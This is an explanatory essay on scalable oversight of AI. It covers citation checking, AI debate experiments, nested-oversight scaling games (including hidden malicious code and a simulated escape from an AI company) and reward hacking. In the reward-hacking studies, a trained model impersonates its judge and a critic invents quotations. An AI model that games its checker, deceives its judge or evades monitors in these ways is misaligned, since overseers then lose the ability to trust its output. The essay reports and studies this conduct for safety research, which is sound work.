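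Going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker, and would give a definite answer if the organizer made no mistakes. Random checks are more useful when each one has a good chance of exposing any error. For example, one random test for the product of two large matrices catches a wrong result at least half the time. Under assumed values for human reliability, five such tests keep the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 5 percent. Multiplying the matrices directly does not, because a person is more likely to make a mistake in one long calculation.

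A report's citations are more like the schedule than the matrices, because checking one citation doesn't show whether an unrelated one supports its claim. The rule also rejects a report after one failed check. That makes sense for a schedule or a proof, but most long reports contain at least one unsupported claim, so a reader who can tolerate a few would do better to estimate the error rate.

Nobody has tested the method with people. The guarantees need a value of c that holds in every round, even if the AI presents its answers in a way that makes mistakes more likely. An average success rate from an experiment would not establish such a value. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but without the random checks or the evidence score. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, the weaker Claude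 Haiku 4.5 accepted 6 percent of those answers, or 9 percent when Sonnet was told that its questioner was a smaller model. On a harder exam, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32 percent of its wrong first answers and only 25 percent of its right ones.

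## What does this imply for overseeing AI systems more capable than their supervisors?

Citation checking is one of the easier kinds of AI oversight, yet reviewers still miss many errors. In two experiments, people judged claims more accurately after two AI systems had argued both sides, but debate helped weaker AI judges less consistently. Developers can also train a writing model on a checker's verdicts, which can improve the model's work for a while but can also teach it to fool the checker.

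In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris defines scalable oversight as the problem of developing ways to judge an AI's actions even when the AI is highly capable. An action might be a change to a program, a step in an experiment or a report with citations.

### Is judging work easier than producing it?

Much of the work on scalable oversight assumes that checking work is easier than producing it. If so, people could hand difficult research to AI systems and still know whether the results were any good. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI models from human feedback, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify an AI's contributions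 to safety research.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is usually easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they play badly themselves, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. His closest example to citation checking is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept it.

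That agreement is less impressive than it looks because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time, so the actual committees' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.39. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees picked the best papers.

Leike lists exceptions, where judging something is harder than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and many nutritional supplements are of poor quality because buyers have no laboratory to test them. He also warns that work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge than honest work. If reviewers can't run a piece of code before approving it, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

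John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the premise comes from a biased selection of problems. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in the class NP are much harder to solve than to check. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so Wentworth argues that this shows only that verification is easier than generation where verification is easy. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

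One commenter replied that a supervisor doesn't have to judge every possible program. A supervisor who asks for a program that stops and gets one too tangled to judge can ask for a clearer one. The commenter added that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security flaw but usually easy to confirm a flaw someone has pointed out. AI systems could therefore help by pointing out flaws.

Wentworth answered that an author who wants to deceive will look for errors that the reviewer can't see. He argued that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The commenter thought that a meaningful chance of catching bad work was enough to make delegation possible. Another reader objected that confirming the flaws an AI reports never shows that there are no others. In a later exchange about *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*,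 Wentworth said that a single hard-to-verify property is enough to block delegation if safety depends on that property, and that he was not claiming most properties are hard to verify.

A reader can confirm a quotation in seconds, but has to read the whole source to rule out a passage elsewhere that qualifies it. If someone else finds such a passage, they can quote it, and the reader can confirm that quotation in seconds too.

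The premise is more plausible as a claim about the cost of good work than about the cost of any work at all. The prices given earlier, about $2 to write a 300-claim report and up to $348 to check it against the literature, seem to contradict the premise because the $2 bought a report that nobody knew to be correct. The cost of producing a report known to be correct would include the cost of checking it.

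### Too many actions to check

Shlegeris thinks people who write about scalable oversight focus too much on actions no human could ever understand. In the case he considers more central, people could judge any one action if they spent enough time on it, but the AI takes too many actions for them to spend that long on each. Better oversight methods would let them judge each action as well as before in less time, or better in the same time.

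Suppose ten reviewers together have 20,000 working hours a year, and an AI system takes a million actions in that year. They can spend 72 seconds on each action. They could instead spend 24 minutes on one action in 20, close to the time the DeepFact experts needed per claim, but they would leave the other 950,000 unchecked.

How much time reviewers should give each action depends partly on how efficiently models learn. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each human judgment, developers might do best to collect far fewer judgments and spend much more on each. He also distinguishes throughput, the number of judgments a budget buys, from latency, the delay before each one arrives. A monthly audit can produce enough judgments to estimate an error rate but deliver them far too late to stop a harmful action. Readers of a report can usually tolerate the delay because they can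 check a claim before relying on it.

Citation checking fits this account well. With enough time, a person can usually decide whether one source supports one claim, but a long report has hundreds of claims. But the DeepFact experts spent a long time on each claim and still missed many errors, and confirmation bias can make reviewers more confident in a wrong answer the longer they research it.

### Easier and harder questions

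Tasks differ greatly in how much easier they are to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on Jason Wei's website, gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Citation checking is in the middle of this range.

| Question | What settles it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
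| Is this computer-checked proof valid? | A program that checks every step | The formal statement may differ from the theorem people had in mind |
| Does this source support this claim? | A careful reading of the source | The claim may be vague, or a qualification may be elsewhere in the source |
| Is this claim true? | The wider evidence | Studies may be missing, outdated or in conflict |
| Is this research plan worth pursuing? | Often nothing, for years | Experts may disagree, or agree and be wrong |

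Computer-checked proofs are the best case for the premise. In 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and some of the proofs were written in Lean, so a computer could check every step. People still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what it should, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and they could check it without being as good at mathematics as the system that found the proof.

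Citation checking shares two of these advantages. The question has only a few possible answers, and the evidence is outside the model, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the AI's account of it. But no program can apply the "according to" test mechanically, and careful people disagree about borderline cases.

At the other extreme, some judgments can't be settled by any source. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, about handing AI safety research over to AI systems, points out that some parts of that research are easier to evaluate than others. An experiment can test a prediction about how a model will behave, but there may be no available test for an argument about how future systems will behave. A reviewer can confirm every citation in such an argument without learning whether its conclusion follows.

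### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The paper gives the example of a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge doesn't know. One debater claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debaters then narrow their disagreement to one logical step simple enough for the judge to check.

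*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of a debate transcript a judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict, and proves that this number can be very small even for complex problems. The proof doesn't show that people will judge those bits correctly. Irving and colleagues raised the same doubt, and also worried that a judge might follow each step of a long debate but lose track of the whole.

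A debate about a citation could be very short. For example, one AI system might quote "Nurses who napped made 30 percent fewer medication errors", and its opponent might quote the next sentence, "The difference disappeared after the second week." The judge has to read only two sentences, if the opponent found the right one.

Two experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time.

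| Experiment | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | Debate | 63.2 percent | 70.1 percent |
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | Single adviser | 61.4 percent | 60.0 percent |
| Science and technology, October 2026 | Debate | 41.3 percent | 57.6 percent |
| Science and technology, October 2026 | Single adviser | 51.3 percent | 48.8 percent |

The COVID-19 results come from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, one arguing for it and the other against. Both had reference sources to cite, and participants could question both. A session took about 11 minutes.

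Debate's advantage over the single adviser was larger among people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1 percent with debate and 55.9 percent with the single adviser. Among skeptics, the figures were 69.0 and 64.3 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. About half of the participants who started with the right answer and then heard a single adviser argue against it ended with the wrong one. An ordinary AI-written report is like the single adviser because nobody presents the other side, although most reports are right much more than half the time.

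*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar topics, including mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

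The improvement from 41.3 to 57.6 percent was statistically significant, but it started from a low level. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put the true accuracy after debate between about 47 and 68 percent, so people may have done little better than guessing. The final 9-point gap between debate and the single adviser could also be due to chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, gave a better result (from 45.8 to 65.3 percent). Discussing the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

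The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent (possibly by chance), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. The larger models had fewer mistakes to correct than the human participants. When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a particular belief, false in half the cases, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50 to 60 percent and GPT-4o from 54 to 61 percent. The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges did as well as people after a debate (69.8 percent), and better when instructed to imitate particular people (78.5 percent).

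*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why AI judges differ so much. One model solved programming or logic problems and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The researchers knew which solutions were right from automatic tests and answer keys. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points (on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions), mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

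The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge also checked the critic's argument. In one pairing where the critic didn't help, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. People in the CSIRO experiment also caught fewer wrong answers when they had an AI explanation instead of the evidence. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique worked as well as a longer debate. They measured only how good the verdicts would be as training rewards and did not train a model on them.

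An alternative is to have the AI systems cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which two models that disagree about an expert-level question look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either can change its answer. Weaker judges reached 62.1 percent accuracy with this method and 49.2 percent with standard debate. The test included only questions where one model was right and the other wrong, so debate did no better than guessing between the two answers. The cooperative method assumes that both models are honest, however, which a supervisor may need to check.

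### Supervising much stronger systems

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or detect a "Houdini". In one, Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, the Guard judges a debate, and the other two are the party game Mafia and a simulated escape from an AI company.

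They rated the models with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard therefore has a 9 percent chance of beating an opponent rated 400 points higher. But a model's skill at a particular game may rise faster or slower than its general ability, so Engels and colleagues estimated the relationship between the two separately for each role in each game.

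They then calculated the chance of success for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so five steps with a 90 percent chance each would give a 59 percent chance overall. With the best number of steps and a 400-point gap in general capability, the calculated chance of success was 51.7 percent in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in the hidden-code game and 9.4 percent in the escape game. The rates were lower still for larger gaps.

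The figure for debate is less reassuring than it seems, because a judge guessing between two sides would be right half the time. However, stronger judges found the truth more often, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading a given judge. The exact percentages are a poor guide to real oversight, since the games are simple and the general ratings came from a website where users vote for the answers they prefer. Nobody has plotted a similar curve for citation checking, with writers and checkers of different strengths.

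### When a checker becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. If a citation checker supplies the reward, the model learns to satisfy the checker, either by supporting its claims properly or by making errors the checker doesn't notice. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* raises the same objection about human reviewers, arguing that training a system to produce work that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards work that fools the reviewer.

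Suppose a report has 20 unsupported claims and the checker catches 16. If training removed exactly the kinds of error that the checker catches, the next report would be much better, with only four unsupported claims, but the checker would catch none of them. Its hit rate on this model's errors would have fallen from 80 percent to zero, and the report would get a perfect score despite the four errors. If training also made the errors the checker misses more common, the report could be worse than before.

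Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed both stages at Google DeepMind. They trained a model to solve competition math problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The trained model's accuracy rose from just under 67 percent to a peak of 72.6 percent, then declined while its reward kept rising. Gaining reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of solutions contained comments in which the model impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

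They then added a critic and trained it at the same time, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, and the judge remained about as reliable as before. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap, but it also made training slower and more complicated.

The critic also learned to cheat. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution it was criticizing. A text search would catch invented quotations, but Kenton and colleagues expect critics to learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Their limit of up to 150 words worked, but it left little room to explain a subtle error.

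Developers already use citation checks as rewards for research agents. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses

citation reward = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × V,

where F is the average harmonic mean of citation recall and precision, and V scores the structure of the citations. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which combines the same kinds of score, the structural part is the share of cited identifiers that match text the agent retrieved. If V is calculated that way, an answer that attached a real but useless citation to every claim would still earn 0.4.

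The judge's instructions can also leave loopholes. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, a statement can count as fully supported if the source backs "most" of its information, so a model might get full marks for a correct finding with one invented detail. In *DR Tulu*, a claim with no citation gets full marks for recall if the judge decides it doesn't need one, which could encourage a model to add obvious statements. Whether a model learns to exploit these loopholes depends on how much easier that is than citing properly.

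Other designs try to close such gaps. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) penalizes an agent that gives more than 3.5 citations per source. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) alters the evidence a model cites and rewards the model if its judgment changes in response, which should discourage post-rationalization. *ATTRICITE* (2026) doesn't use an AI judge for its main reward. It trains a small model to find the paper that a published author cited in a given passage, choosing from papers the model has retrieved from a scholarly index. The model can't invent a paper or earn this reward by persuading a judge, but the reward treats the author's choice as correct, and human authors also cite the wrong work sometimes.

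Outsiders often can't tell which of these rules shaped an agent. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), developers who release a research agent typically publish the model and its training data but not a version of the reward that others can run. The survey also notes that a reward calculated from an old copy of a web page can teach an agent to report outdated facts confidently.

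Direct evidence on how such rewards affect citations is limited. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or produce answers people prefer. On 900 questions about law, science and medicine, the fabrication rate rose from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent after the further training. Asking for citations made the trained versions fabricate far more, and had a larger effect than asking for a longer answer. It did not have this effect on base models overall. A scoring model that saw only surface features, such as the number of citations, scored the trained versions' answers higher 86 percent of the time.

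This is what reward hacking would look like, but one of the study's results counts against it. Naboulsi had predicted that further training would raise fabrication most on the questions where it was most tempting, and it didn't. A simpler explanation is that a model trained to follow instructions will supply citations when asked, whether or not it knows any. Naboulsi didn't change the reward during training, so the results can't show which explanation is right, and the study's verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

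There is some evidence that an imperfect checker can improve a model's work. In the ALCE experiment, which picked the best of four answers by the checker's score, human judges confirmed about half of the gain in citation recall. Choosing among four answers is a much weaker test of a checker than thousands of training steps, but the math experiment suggests that even long training on an imperfect judge helps at first. It is hard to know when to stop, because the reward keeps rising after the work starts getting worse. Developers can find that point only by having somebody the model isn't trained to satisfy, such as a human expert, check a sample of its output.

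### How far do results on citations carry over?

One argument for pessimism is that people struggle even with citation checking, which ought to be easy because the question is narrow and the evidence is there to read. If experts miss a quarter or more of planted errors in their own fields, and readers seldom open the sources, people will presumably do worse at judging a long plan or an unfamiliar experiment.

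However, citation checking lacks some advantages that other kinds of oversight have. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, while an unsupported sentence causes no visible failure. A company can also limit what an AI agent can do, require approval for risky steps, and undo many mistakes. Poor citation checking is therefore weak evidence that oversight will fail where feedback is better.

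Citation results may also make oversight look easier than it is. Most errors in these studies were ordinary mistakes or were planted by researchers, but a system trying to hide something would put it where checkers are weakest. Checking a random sample also offers little protection against one disastrous action among thousands. A report with three bad citations in 300 is usually still useful, but an agent that deletes the wrong database once in 300 tasks may not be. Citation checkers can also consult a document the AI didn't write, whereas someone supervising a long task may have little to go on except the agent's own account.

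The biggest difference is that a more capable model doesn't necessarily make citations harder to check, because the reader compares a sentence with a source, and the source is the same whoever cites it. We can therefore learn a good deal from this field's results about Shlegeris's problem, in which people could judge each item but there are too many, and much less about work that people couldn't judge with any amount of time. Citation checking would test that second problem too if the reader couldn't understand the sources, for example if an AI system cited a thousand-page argument by another AI system in a field that no person had studied.
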